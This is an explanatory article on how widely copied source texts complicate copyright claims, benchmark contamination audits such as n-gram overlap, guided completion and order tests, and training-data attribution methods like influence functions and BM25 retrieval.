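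A German court ruled in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that both the lyrics a model outputs and the memorized lyrics encoded in its weights can be infringing copies. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers, brought the case, and the ruling was under appeal in January 2026. Many websites carry the same song lyrics, but if the legal question is whether a model contains or outputs a protected song, the plaintiff may not need to show which website supplied it.

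Other claims depend more on the individual work. The open-weight study, co-written by legal scholars, argues that memorization is a poor basis for class actions because it varies so much between books, even those by the same author. It also argues that a model which has memorized much of a book could itself count as a derivative work, though US courts have so far been unreceptive. For either argument, a plaintiff would have to separate the author's own prose from the scripture, speeches and poems that the book quotes.

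Widespread copies of a book are a larger obstacle when the accusation is about how a developer acquired it. A model that recites *1984* could have learned it from a pirated collection, a licensed edition or scattered web pages. To prove that the developer used the pirated collection, a plaintiff would need download records, a copy of the training data or model output containing wording unique to that collection.

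## How familiar source material misleads benchmark contamination audits

Benchmark builders often take their material from sources that developers also favour for training, such as Wikipedia for reading-comprehension tests and popular GitHub repositories for coding tests. A model can therefore have learned a benchmark's source text well without having trained on the benchmark, just as it can reproduce *1984* without having trained on a particular file of the novel.

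### Source, question and answer

Suppose a Wikipedia entry says that a village has 377 people in 142 households. A benchmark quotes the entry and asks how many more people than households there are. A model may have trained on the entry alone, on the entry with the question, or on both with the answer, 235. Training on the entry alone helps little, because the benchmark gives the entry to every model and the entry doesn't include the answer. A model that has also seen the answer can skip the subtraction.

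When GPT-3's developers checked for overlap between benchmarks and training data, the check flagged three reading-comprehension benchmarks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that every match they inspected came from the source text, and that the training data didn't contain the questions with their answers. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of the C4 web corpus, also separates leaked inputs from inputs leaked with their labels. One of the tests it checked for leaked inputs was QNLI, which asks whether a Wikipedia sentence answers a question. QNLI's sentences had the highest leak rate of any inputs checked and its questions had the lowest, probably because many websites copy the sentences but few carry the questions.

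SWE-bench gives a model a real bug report and the code from before the fix, then runs hidden tests on the model's solution. One task comes from Django, a popular Python framework for building websites. Django's login function queried the database even without a username, and the fix adds two lines that make the function return early.

Training on a project's source code can expose a model to the answer to a benchmark problem. A model trained on a copy of Django that predates a two-line bug fix has seen only the surrounding code, while one trained on a later copy has also seen the fix, even if it never saw the bug report or the benchmark.

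### Overlap checks and perplexity

Google's PaLM developers classed an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data, according to *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). An item with a 120-token Wikipedia passage and a 10-token question has 123 8-grams, 113 of which lie entirely within the passage. If the training data includes that passage, it contains at least those 113, or about 92% of the total, so the rule flags the item even if the question appears nowhere in the data. A famous quotation or a licence header can cause the same false positive.

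The check also misses paraphrases. Changing one token in every eight removes all the matches, even if the question and answer keep their meaning. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, cite earlier work in which leaked paraphrases and translations still raised scores.

Some developers therefore check whether overlap goes with better performance. *HRM-Text* (2026) adapts a method from the Llama models, which groups test items by how much of their text matches the training data. Items with less than 20% overlap are "clean", and those with 80% or more are "dirty". For each group, the developers calculate

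Z = (group's average score − expected average) / standard deviation of that average

where the expected average and its standard deviation are for random groups of the same size. A high Z for the dirty items suggests that exposure helped. But items that quote widely copied articles may also be easier because the model knows more about their subjects. GPT-3's developers found that removing flagged items usually made a negligible difference, even though a quarter of their benchmarks had potential contamination above 50%. They concluded that either their check overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect.

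Perplexity has the same weakness as overlap if an auditor scores the whole item. Suppose the model's loss per token is 0.5 on a long memorized passage and 3.0 on a short question. The average for the item is 0.69. If the passage were unfamiliar and had a loss of 2.5, the average would be 2.54, even with the same loss on the question. Scoring only the question avoids this error, but scoring only the answer introduces another, because a capable model can give the right answer a high probability by working it out. Likelihood tests detect GSM8K easily, but its word problems don't quote a source passage.

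### Asking a model to complete the benchmark

An auditor who sees only a model's output can ask the model to finish a benchmark item. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) describes a method called guided completion, in which the prompt names the benchmark and the split (training or test), gives the start of an item and its label if it has one, and asks for the rest exactly as it appears in the dataset. A second, general prompt asks for a completion without naming the benchmark.

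The auditor tests ten random items from a split and applies one of two rules. The first flags the split if the guided completions match the originals significantly better than the general ones. The second uses GPT-4 to judge the guided completions and flags the split if there is at least one exact match or two near-exact matches.

The second rule agreed with human judges in 27 of 28 cases, covering 14 dataset splits and two OpenAI models. The judges applied the same rule to the completions, so their agreement doesn't measure how well the rule detects training data. As a better check, Golchin and Surdeanu trained GPT-3.5 further on parts of three datasets and obtained at least one exact match from each. That experiment confirms that the method can detect real exposure, but doesn't show how often it would flag a model that had trained only on the source text.

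In one of Golchin and Surdeanu's examples, an item from the language-understanding test WNLI, a dog chases a cat up a tree, and "It waited at the top." Given the guided prompt, which names the benchmark, GPT-4 produced the dataset's next sentence exactly: "The cat waited at the top." Given the general prompt, which doesn't name it, GPT-4 wrote a longer sentence with the same meaning. Golchin and Surdeanu argue that only contamination can explain an improvement from naming the benchmark. But the name also indicates the format, in which the second sentence replaces a pronoun with a noun, so a model that knows the format could produce this sentence without having seen the item.

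The method also flagged the AG News and XSum test sets, both made from news articles, as contaminated for GPT-4. XSum's reference summaries are the articles' opening sentences, so a model could learn an article and its summary from the original web page. Golchin and Surdeanu acknowledge that web-sourced text can cause partial matches by chance, and that their method doesn't distinguish between types of contamination.

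Guided completion can also easily miss exposure. OLMo 2 32B reproduced 0.74% of 50-token stretches of Wikipedia. At that rate, a test of ten items would yield at least one exact match only about 7% of the time.

### The order test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for contamination using the order of a benchmark's items instead of the items themselves. If a benchmark lists its items in random order, there is no reason to expect a model that never trained on the file to assign that order a higher probability than any other, but a model that did may have learned which item follows which.

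The auditor joins the items into one long text and computes its log-probability in the published order and in *m* random shuffles. Then

p = (1 + number of shuffles more likely than the published order) / (1 + *m*)

The formula works like the one in the conformal test, with shuffles in place of controls. Every shuffle contains the same items, so a memorized Wikipedia paragraph raises the likelihood of every order and gives the published order no systematic advantage.

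This version needs many shuffles to reach a very low p-value. A faster version divides the benchmark into blocks of consecutive items. For each block, the auditor subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from the log-probability of the published order. The auditor then uses a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero.

Oren and colleagues tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model, after inserting ten test sets of about 500 to 1,500 items into its training data. For the three sets inserted once, the p-values were between 0.16 and 0.48, so the test did not detect them. For every set inserted ten or more times, p was below one in ten billion. In another experiment, the test became reliable at about four copies.

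An audit of public models found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. Among the 38 p-values reported, at least one that low would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

The guarantee depends on **exchangeability**, meaning that before anyone trains on the benchmark, every order of its items is equally probable. Questions that follow the order of a Wikipedia article violate this assumption. Suppose a benchmark's questions follow an article on a city, covering its founding, then its wars, then its present population. Each item leads to the next, and names from early paragraphs recur in later ones. A good language model will assign this order a higher probability than a shuffled one even if it has seen neither the article nor the benchmark. Training on the article will widen the gap, so familiarity with the source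 no longer affects every order equally.

Oren and colleagues excluded 14 of MMLU's 57 exams because their contamination test flagged those exams even in models that couldn't have trained on MMLU, including one trained only on biomedical text.

The same problem could affect *MEGAVERSE* (2023), which used the order test to flag several multilingual benchmarks in instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One was XQuAD, which contains translated questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, often several per paragraph. The test didn't flag the base version of Gemma, which is some evidence that ordering isn't the whole explanation. An auditor could reduce the risk by keeping each article's questions together and shuffling only the articles. Oren and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators shuffle the items before publication and say that they did.

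If a benchmark was properly shuffled, a positive result is evidence that the model was trained on the published file or a copy in the same order. The test can still miss questions that leaked individually.

### Naming the faulty file

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 SWE-bench tasks from 12 Python repositories, all checked by software engineers. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only a repository's name and a bug report, and asked which file needed changing. They compared the models' results on benchmark tasks with their results on newer issues from the same repositories and on issues from seven other popular repositories, such as NumPy and PyTorch.

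| Tasks | Range across models | Average | Average when the report contains no file path or import |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% | 67% | 59% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% | 64% | 57% |
| Newer issues, same repositories | 43–59% | 50% | 39% |
| Other popular repositories | 46–56% | 50% | 37% |

(These figures come from the values on the paper's charts. Its text gives a higher range, 50–68%, for the newer issues.)

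Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorized both individual tasks and the 12 repositories. The charts support the first conclusion better than the second. Models did no better on newer issues from SWE-bench's repositories than on issues from other popular projects, so the results show no sign of special knowledge of the 12 repositories. Models seem to reach about 50% accuracy from bug reports and general familiarity with well-known code. An auditor who saw only the 67% accuracy would attribute far too much of it to leaked tasks.

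The remaining gap of about 17 points is specific to the benchmark's tasks and persists when the reports contain no file paths. Leaked tasks or fixes could explain it, but so could the age of the issues. Newer issues may concern files that developers added or moved after the models were trained, so the models couldn't have learned those files' current paths in training.

In another experiment, the functions that needed fixing were removed and models had to rewrite them. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences in Claude 4 Opus's output matched the official fix, compared with 18.2% on newer issues. On the newer issues, most models' output looked more like the buggy code than the fixed code, as one would expect from models that know the repository but have never seen the fix.

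### OpenAI's audit and the disguised repositories

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reviews 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and reports serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three newer models about each task for up to 15 turns, and all three reproduced details of some fixes or bug reports. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

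The published examples are evidence of different kinds of exposure. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted lines that a fix had deleted from Astropy, an astronomy library. The prompt described the change, so the model could have quoted them after training only on an old copy of Astropy. GPT-5.2 reproduced the two-line Django fix, which it could have learned from a copy of Django made after the fix. Gemini 3 Flash is the clearest case of exposure to a task. Given only the task's identifier, it produced details of both the bug report and the fix, so it had probably trained on the benchmark or on a page discussing the bug.

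A model's knowledge of a source can still make its score misleading. The tests for one Django task require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the parameter and the Django version that introduced it, both of which are in the release notes. A model without that knowledge could write a reasonable fix and fail the tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement because its checks found fewer and milder signs of contamination there. It later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken by faulty tests or descriptions, not because answers had leaked. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that Anthropic screened SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorization and excluded the flagged ones from Claude Opus 4.7's headline scores.

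In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much familiar code helps models. They reworded bug reports, renamed files and functions throughout each repository, and reordered or rewrote some of the code without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Model | Original | Reworded report only | Renamed code only | All changes |
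|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Rewording the reports made almost no difference, so the models apparently didn't depend on recognizing the exact text of the question. Renaming the code did make a difference, and more than 80% of the extra steps under the full set of changes went into exploring the repository, which suggests the models were familiar with the source.

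New names could also make the code harder for anyone to understand. To check this, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model, and it solved 19 (17.27%) with or without the changes. A drop in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, so the control can't firmly rule out added difficulty.

The same study reports "clear data-leakage evidence" for more than 65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. But that figure includes cases where a model only named an affected file or function, which models can often do for issues outside the benchmark. Models recalled part of the fix or its tests for over 18% of tasks, and this share is a better guide to leaked answers.

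### When exposure raises scores

Jiang and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch to measure the effects of different kinds of exposure to test data. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark built from Wikipedia, a model without added test data scored 9.07 out of 100. Adding the test texts raised the score to 9.78, and adding the prompts and answers as well raised it to 11.45. But on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative, adding the texts alone helped more than adding them with answers.

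Translation makes it easier to separate exposure to a text from exposure to a question with its answer, because the question is a sentence in one language and the answer is the same sentence in another. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) first removed existing overlap from their test data, then trained models on 325 billion tokens with and without leaked test sentences. Leaking sentence pairs raised scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation, by up to 30 points for an 8-billion-parameter model and up to about 9 points for a 1-billion-parameter model. Leaking only the originals or only the translations had small and inconsistent effects. The large gains didn't carry over to a newer test set, so they weren't a general improvement in translation.

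A few copies of a benchmark in the training data may not be enough to raise scores when the answers are longer. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) added up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set to the training data of models with 34 to 344 million parameters. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly more problems than uncontaminated models did. At about 100 copies, their scores rose sharply. The gains vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems.

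Because the training sets are so small, 100 copies of the test set make up about 2% of the largest model's training data and 20% of the smallest's, far more than an accidental leak would. The threshold of 100 copies therefore can't be applied directly to commercial models. Even a single copy noticeably lowered the loss on the test set, so a likelihood test can detect exposure that has no visible effect on the benchmark score.

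Later training can hide the effect of a leak. Kocyigit and Yildirim inserted five copies of GSM8K and MBPP, a set of Python exercises, near the start of a further 25 billion tokens of pretraining. Scores jumped, but by the end the gap between contaminated and clean models was close to zero. With more copies, some of the effect can last. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that 144 copies still had a statistically significant effect after long further training.

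The gap in Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment returned after post-training on separate, uncontaminated examples, reaching about 2 to 4 percentage points in most cases. After supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from worked solutions, contaminated models did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on similar benchmarks that hadn't leaked, so part of the gain was real skill. Kocyigit and Yildirim trained each version only once, and their error bars don't include variation between training runs, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

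## How repeated sources distort data attribution

GPT-5.2 could have learned the two-line Django fix from the repository itself, from one of its many copies, or from a page about the benchmark. Researchers use data attribution to try to identify which training documents caused such an output. They can remove documents and retrain the model, use the model's gradients to estimate the effect of removing them, or search the training data for text that resembles the output. These methods can give different results even with full access to the training data, especially when many documents contain the same content.

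### One fact in many copies

Suppose a model learns a fact if and only if its training data contains at least one of *n* identical documents. The model scores 1 if it knows the fact and 0 if it doesn't.

The simplest measure of a document's effect is **leave-one-out**, the model's performance when trained on all the data minus its performance when trained without that document. If only one document states a fact, and the model scores 1 when it has learned the fact and 0 when it hasn't, then removing that document has an effect of 1. If the data contains two or more copies of the document, each copy has an effect of 0 because the model can still learn the fact from another copy, even though these copies are its only source for the fact.

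*Data Shapley* (2019) argues that leave-one-out doesn't value data fairly and proposes the **Shapley value**, a rule from game theory for dividing credit. A document's Shapley value is the average change it makes when documents are added to the training set one at a time in random order. Of *n* identical copies, the first one added gets a credit of 1 and the others get 0. Each copy is equally likely to be first, so its Shapley value is 1/*n*.

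| Copies | Effect of removing one | Shapley value of each | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 1 |

As with counterfactual memorization, removing one copy of a text shows the effect of withdrawing a single page, while removing every copy shows whether the model depends on the text at all. The Shapley value is a way to divide a payment, and a publisher's share depends on how many others copy the text. If 999 sites mirror an article, the original publisher gets a thousandth of the credit.

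The equal split follows from two rules that *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) lists among the Shapley axioms. Documents that always contribute equally must get the same value, and all the values must add up to the model's total performance. Some researchers think the second rule is unnecessary for valuing data. Without it, the copies must still get the same value, but that value needn't be 1/*n*.

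Real learning is more gradual than in the all-or-nothing example. In the KTH experiment, each extra copy of a paper had a small effect. The example better describes text that a model already predicts with near certainty, such as a common licence header.

### Estimating removal from gradients

Retraining a large model once per document is impossible, so researchers approximate leave-one-out with **influence functions**. For a training document *z* and an output *q*, the formula, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give it, is

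influence(*z*, *q*) = ∇L(*q*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's loss. ∇L(*z*), the gradient of the loss on the document, lists how that loss would change if each parameter increased slightly, and ∇L(*q*) does the same for the output. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into an estimate of how far the parameters would shift without the document. They shift less in directions that the rest of the training data constrains more. Multiplying this shift by ∇L(*q*)ᵀ gives an estimate of how much the loss on the output would change.

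Dividing the result by N, the number of training documents, gives the estimated rise in the output's loss if the developer removed document *z* and retrained. A positive value means the document supported the output. The estimate starts from the effect of a tiny reduction in the document's weight and assumes the loss keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches zero.

The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, but language models rarely reach one. The Hessian is also far too large to compute for billions of parameters, so every practical method approximates it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore interprets the score as the model's response to giving a sentence more weight, rather than as a direct prediction of the result of retraining.

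Repetition weakens the signal further because gradients shrink as the model learns a text. For a single token, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's raw score for the correct token has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. This is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99, a fiftyfold drop. If the model predicts both the document and the output this well, the product of their gradients is about 2,500 times smaller, before any correction by the Hessian. Researchers call this saturation. A text can have low influence at the end of training because the model learned it thoroughly much earlier.

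Adding up individual scores can underestimate or overestimate a group's effect. In the example with *n* copies, leave-one-out gives each copy a score of zero, so the sum is zero while the group's true effect is 1. If each copy is instead scored by adding it to a dataset with no copies, each scores 1 and the sum is *n*. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that related examples often have a total effect much larger than the sum of their separate effects.

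*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun et al., 2026) adds a term for each pair of documents to the ordinary sum of individual influences. The term is positive when the two documents push the model in similar directions. For *k* identical documents, the ordinary sum grows with *k* and the added part with *k*². If the two parts are 0.001 and 0.0001 for one document, they are 0.1 and 1.0 for 100 copies, so the ordinary sum misses about 90% of the estimated effect.

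On six combinations of dataset and small model, this correction tracked the results of actually removing groups substantially better than the ordinary sum did. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, choosing fine-tuning examples by their individual influence did worse than choosing at random, which Heo and colleagues attribute to redundancy among the top-ranked examples. Their method, which penalizes similarity to examples already chosen, did best on five of seven tasks.

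In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead train an encoder on the results of 10,000 small fine-tuning runs to predict how a group of examples will affect a model. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with retraining, the encoder averaged 26.2, compared with 18.5 for the best gradient-based method. Even the encoder gives only a rough estimate of what removing a group would do.

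### Searching the training text

BM25, the standard text retrieval method, ranks documents by the words they share with the output and gives rare words more weight. It uses no gradients or any other information from the model, so it would return the same documents for the same output even if the model had trained on none of them.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a verbatim tracing tool that searches the full training data of OLMo models, about 4.6 trillion tokens, and returns results for a typical response in about 4.5 seconds. The tool first uses the infini-gram index to find the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the data. It keeps a number of stretches equal to 5% of the response's length in tokens, choosing those whose tokens are individually rarest. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks all the documents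 by BM25 similarity to the user's prompt and the response.

Most matching stretches of text occur ten times or fewer, so the tool usually shows every source. When a stretch occurs more often, the tool picks ten sources at random. If a licence header has 5,000 copies, each file has a 0.2% chance of appearing. Like the membership score DC-PDD, the tool measures rarity by single tokens, so a widely quoted phrase can look distinctive. The tool's developers warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output. The model could equally have learned the wording from an identical copy outside the sample, and the tool doesn't show near-copies at all.

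### Stating a fact and influencing its prediction

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods can find the sentences that taught a model a fact. They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual language model, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts and kept only the facts it learned during this fine-tuning. For each fact, the methods ranked the sentences that state it among about 300 distractors. The researchers scored each method by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a fact 1 if a correct sentence comes first, 0.5 if the highest-ranked correct sentence comes second, and so on, then averages these scores across facts.

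BM25 scored 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the best gradient method and 0.64 for similarity between the model's internal representations. The researchers suspected that mT5 had already seen similar sentences in pretraining, so it would learn little from any one fine-tuning sentence. With invented facts about invented entities, the gradient method scored 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. This reversal fits their explanation, but they had also given each entity several names, which makes word matching harder. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from removing earlier exposure.

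Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) extended the comparison to pretraining in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, then searched all 365 million passages in C4 for those related to 5,415 facts. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient, corrects it for parameters that tend to have large gradients, and scales it to length 1. A passage's score is the dot product of its gradient and the output's, so it measures how closely the two gradients point in the same direction.

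The researchers measured a retrieved passage's influence by training the finished model on it for one more step and recording the change in the probability of the correct answer.

| Method | Fact stated in one of the top ten passages | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Text embeddings | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |
| Gradients scaled to length 1, without TrackStar's full correction | 39.3% | +1.95% |
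| Gradients not scaled | 1.5% | +0.04% |

BM25 is better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but the passages TrackStar finds change the prediction more. Poor retrieval by BM25 does not fully explain this difference. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar chose.

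The influence test measures the effect of one more exposure at the end of training, not which passages the model learned the fact from. If a fact appears 10,000 times in C4, one more statement of it may have almost no effect, even though the model learned the fact from such statements. Redundancy could therefore explain some of the gap between the two measures. Chang and colleagues found that nearly 40% of TrackStar's top passages stated the fact when its two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, but the share was lower when they appeared together in 10,000 or more. They suggest saturation and badly formed questions as possible causes.

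In one example of saturation, the model correctly placed the Munich Symphony Orchestra in Germany, but TrackStar's top passage was a recording credit for the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. An auditor who took this passage as the source of the model's knowledge would miss the many pages that say Munich is in Germany.

### Large gradients and short sentences

A long document can also look more important than it is, because its gradient is the sum of many tokens' gradients and can be large even if little of the text concerns the output. Suppose a web page has a gradient of length 50 and a cosine similarity of 0.05 with the output's gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A relevant sentence has a gradient of length 2 and a similarity of 0.6. If the output's gradient has length 1 and the score is the dot product, the page scores 2.5 and the sentence 1.2. Scaling every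 gradient to length 1, called unit normalization, changes the scores to 0.05 and 0.6, which ranks the sentence first.

Without this correction, Chang and colleagues often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. Akyürek and colleagues found that dropping it lowered the gradient method's score by 33 points on a 100-point scale when they used mT5's pretraining checkpoints, but by only about 3 points when they used the fine-tuned ones.

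Normalization introduces its own bias towards very short texts. When Sindlinger and colleagues traced facts in a model trained on Wikipedia, 22% of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The city's name makes up most of such a fragment, so the fragment's gradient points strongly towards that city. Normalization also discards the size of the effect, so a high normalized score doesn't mean that removing the document would noticeably change the output.

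### Comparing a source with its share of the corpus

Sheer numbers can make a source prominent too. If a ranking were random, a source with 30% of the documents would fill about 30% of the top places. Researchers can correct for this by calculating **enrichment**:

enrichment = (source's share of the top-ranked text) / (source's share of the corpus)

A source's enrichment is its share of the top documents for a question divided by its share of the corpus. If 2% of the top documents come from Wikipedia and Wikipedia makes up 0.1% of the corpus, roughly its share of OLMo 2's pretraining mix, its enrichment is 20. If Wikipedia makes up 7%, roughly its share of one of OLMo 2's mid-training mixes, its enrichment is about 0.3, which is lower than chance would predict. An auditor therefore needs to know which training stage the ranking covers and how often the developer repeated each source.

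*Under the Influence* shows how raw shares can mislead. Sindlinger and colleagues trained pairs of GPT-2-style models, one on all the data and one without the sentences that support particular facts. They examined only facts that the full model knew and the filtered model didn't. For the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences among the ten most influential for each fact named just one of its two entities, such as Paris without France, and only 19% named both.

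However, sentences that name one entity are much more common. Suppose that, among five million candidate sentences, 5,000 name one of a fact's entities and 50 name both. Enrichment is then 660 for sentences that name one entity and 19,000 for those that name both. The method would strongly favour sentences that name both, even though they fill less than a fifth of the top places.

The choice of facts limits what this experiment can show about heavily represented text. The study excludes any fact that a model still gets right after filtering, perhaps because of paraphrases or other clues, so its results may not apply to facts with the most redundant support.

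A well-known claim that models learn to reason from code and worked procedures relies heavily on comparing each source's share of the most influential documents with its share of the training data. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) ranked five million pretraining documents by their influence on answers from two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For mathematical questions, Stack Exchange supplied ten times as many of the most influential documents as its share of the training data would predict, and other code sources supplied about twice as many as their share would predict.

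Similar patterns appeared at the bottom of the rankings, among documents estimated to make the answers less likely. Large gradients probably don't explain these patterns, because Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the size of the document's gradient. The result is good evidence that code strongly influences mathematical answers, but it doesn't establish that code helps more than it hurts.

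They didn't report a base rate for procedural documents, but a rough calculation suggests that these were overrepresented too. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, 38 of the 2,000 entries in the 7-billion-parameter model's top 100 lists (1.9%) showed how to calculate a slope. We would expect that many by chance only if about 95,000 of the five million documents showed how to calculate a slope, which is implausible.

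The ranking covered only a sample of the training data. A random sample will usually include some copies of a heavily repeated text, but will often miss a document that occurs once. If the model had learned a particular calculation from a rare page, the study would probably not have found that page.

### Removing what the ranking selects

Enrichment in a ranking doesn't show that removing the selected text would change the model. To test this, Dai and colleagues trained small models on English Wikipedia and ranked the sentences by influence on 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that contain the construction itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the corpus), and retrained. As a control, they removed random sentences with the same lengths and similar word frequencies.

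Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more for all 15 phenomena, with a median extra loss of about 12 percentage points. For five phenomena, the corpus also had enough direct examples for the researchers to remove 60,000 of those instead, which lowered accuracy less than removing the indirect ones. One likely reason is that many other direct examples stayed in the training data. A small effect from removing part of a common source is therefore weak evidence that the source as a whole doesn't matter.

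Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, don't tie influence to any particular output. They measure how far a training example moves the model towards its final parameters:

influence = (squared distance to the final parameters before the update) − (squared distance after it)

A positive value means the update moved the model closer. The researchers estimated this value for individual examples at saved checkpoints of Pythia models, in 18 configurations. To keep common subjects from dominating the ranking, they drew 100 examples from each of 26 subject areas at each stage. Literature aligned more strongly with the path to the final model early in training, while science and technology did later.

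Equal sampling makes this a fair comparison of typical examples. The comparison does not measure a subject's total influence, which also depends on how many of its examples the model trained on. Frequency can also still affect the result. A subject that makes up much of the training data helps determine the model's final parameters, so its examples may align with those parameters partly for that reason.

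### Can Wikipedia editors change a model?

Wikipedia's prominence in training data suggests that its editors could influence language models. Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, conclude that one group, Pro-Animal Wikipedians, already does. The group had made 125 edits across 115 pages, adding sourced material on animal welfare to articles about companies, politicians and other subjects.

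The researchers first paired each of 36 edited sections with another section of the same article. They used TrackStar to rank the 72 sections by influence on Llama 3.1 8B's answers. For 80 questions about animal welfare, the edited sections filled 68.0% of the top five places, compared with a base rate of 50%. For 90 other questions about the same subjects, such as how many stores a supermarket has, they filled 51.7%, which is consistent with chance. The pairing controls for the article's popularity, and the second set of questions makes it unlikely that the edited sections scored well just because they were longer or better written.

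TrackStar can score any text, including text the model never trained on. The result shows that the model's gradients for sections about animal welfare match its gradients for questions about animal welfare, but it isn't evidence that Llama learned anything from these edits.

For a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 236 documents, half of them edited sections and half random passages from Wikipedia. They used MAGIC, a method that traces influence back through every training step, to estimate the effect of removing each document. In all five runs, each with the documents in a different order, the ten most influential documents for the animal-welfare questions were all edited sections. For the general questions, four to six of the top ten were edited sections.

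This is convincing evidence about the fine-tuned model, but edited sections made up half of its training data. In a corpus the size of C4, 118 documents would make up about one in every three million. The experiment also had no competing sources. Because the edits cite published material, much of their information about a company's egg policy should also appear in news reports or company statements. In pretraining, the model could learn the same facts from those documents, so removing the edits might change very little.

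In a final experiment, Brazilek and colleagues trained one model on the edited sections and another on the random passages. On animal-welfare text, the first model had a perplexity of 8.4 and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model. The abstract describes this text as held-out, but the methods section appears to describe testing the models on the same sections used for training. If so, part of the first model's improvement comes from memorizing those sections.

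The random passages are also a weak control because they cover different topics from the edits, so some of the improvement could come from training on any animal-welfare text. Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they would need animal-welfare text by other writers to isolate the effect of the group's framing. They also measured how well the models predict text, not what a chatbot tells its users. The study makes it plausible that Wikipedia edits affect what models learn about a narrow topic, but it remains unknown whether these 125 edits changed any model during pretraining.

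## Which audit designs still work, and for which claims

An auditor can ask five kinds of question about a text, and the claims below are ordered from easiest to hardest to support. The hardest question is whether 125 Wikipedia edits changed a model.

| Claim | Evidence it requires | If thousands of other copies exist |
|---|---|---|
| The model knows this text | It predicts or recites the text better than comparable unseen texts | Easy to show |
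| It trained on some copy | A long recitation that has no other likely explanation, or a match in the training data | Easy to show, and often near certain in advance |
| It trained on this collection | Marked texts, matched non-members or the developer's records | Possible only with material found nowhere else |
| It trained on this particular copy | A random mark unique to the copy, or a record of the file | Out of reach without the mark or the record |
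| The model needed this copy for some behaviour | Retraining without the copy | Retraining would almost always show no effect |

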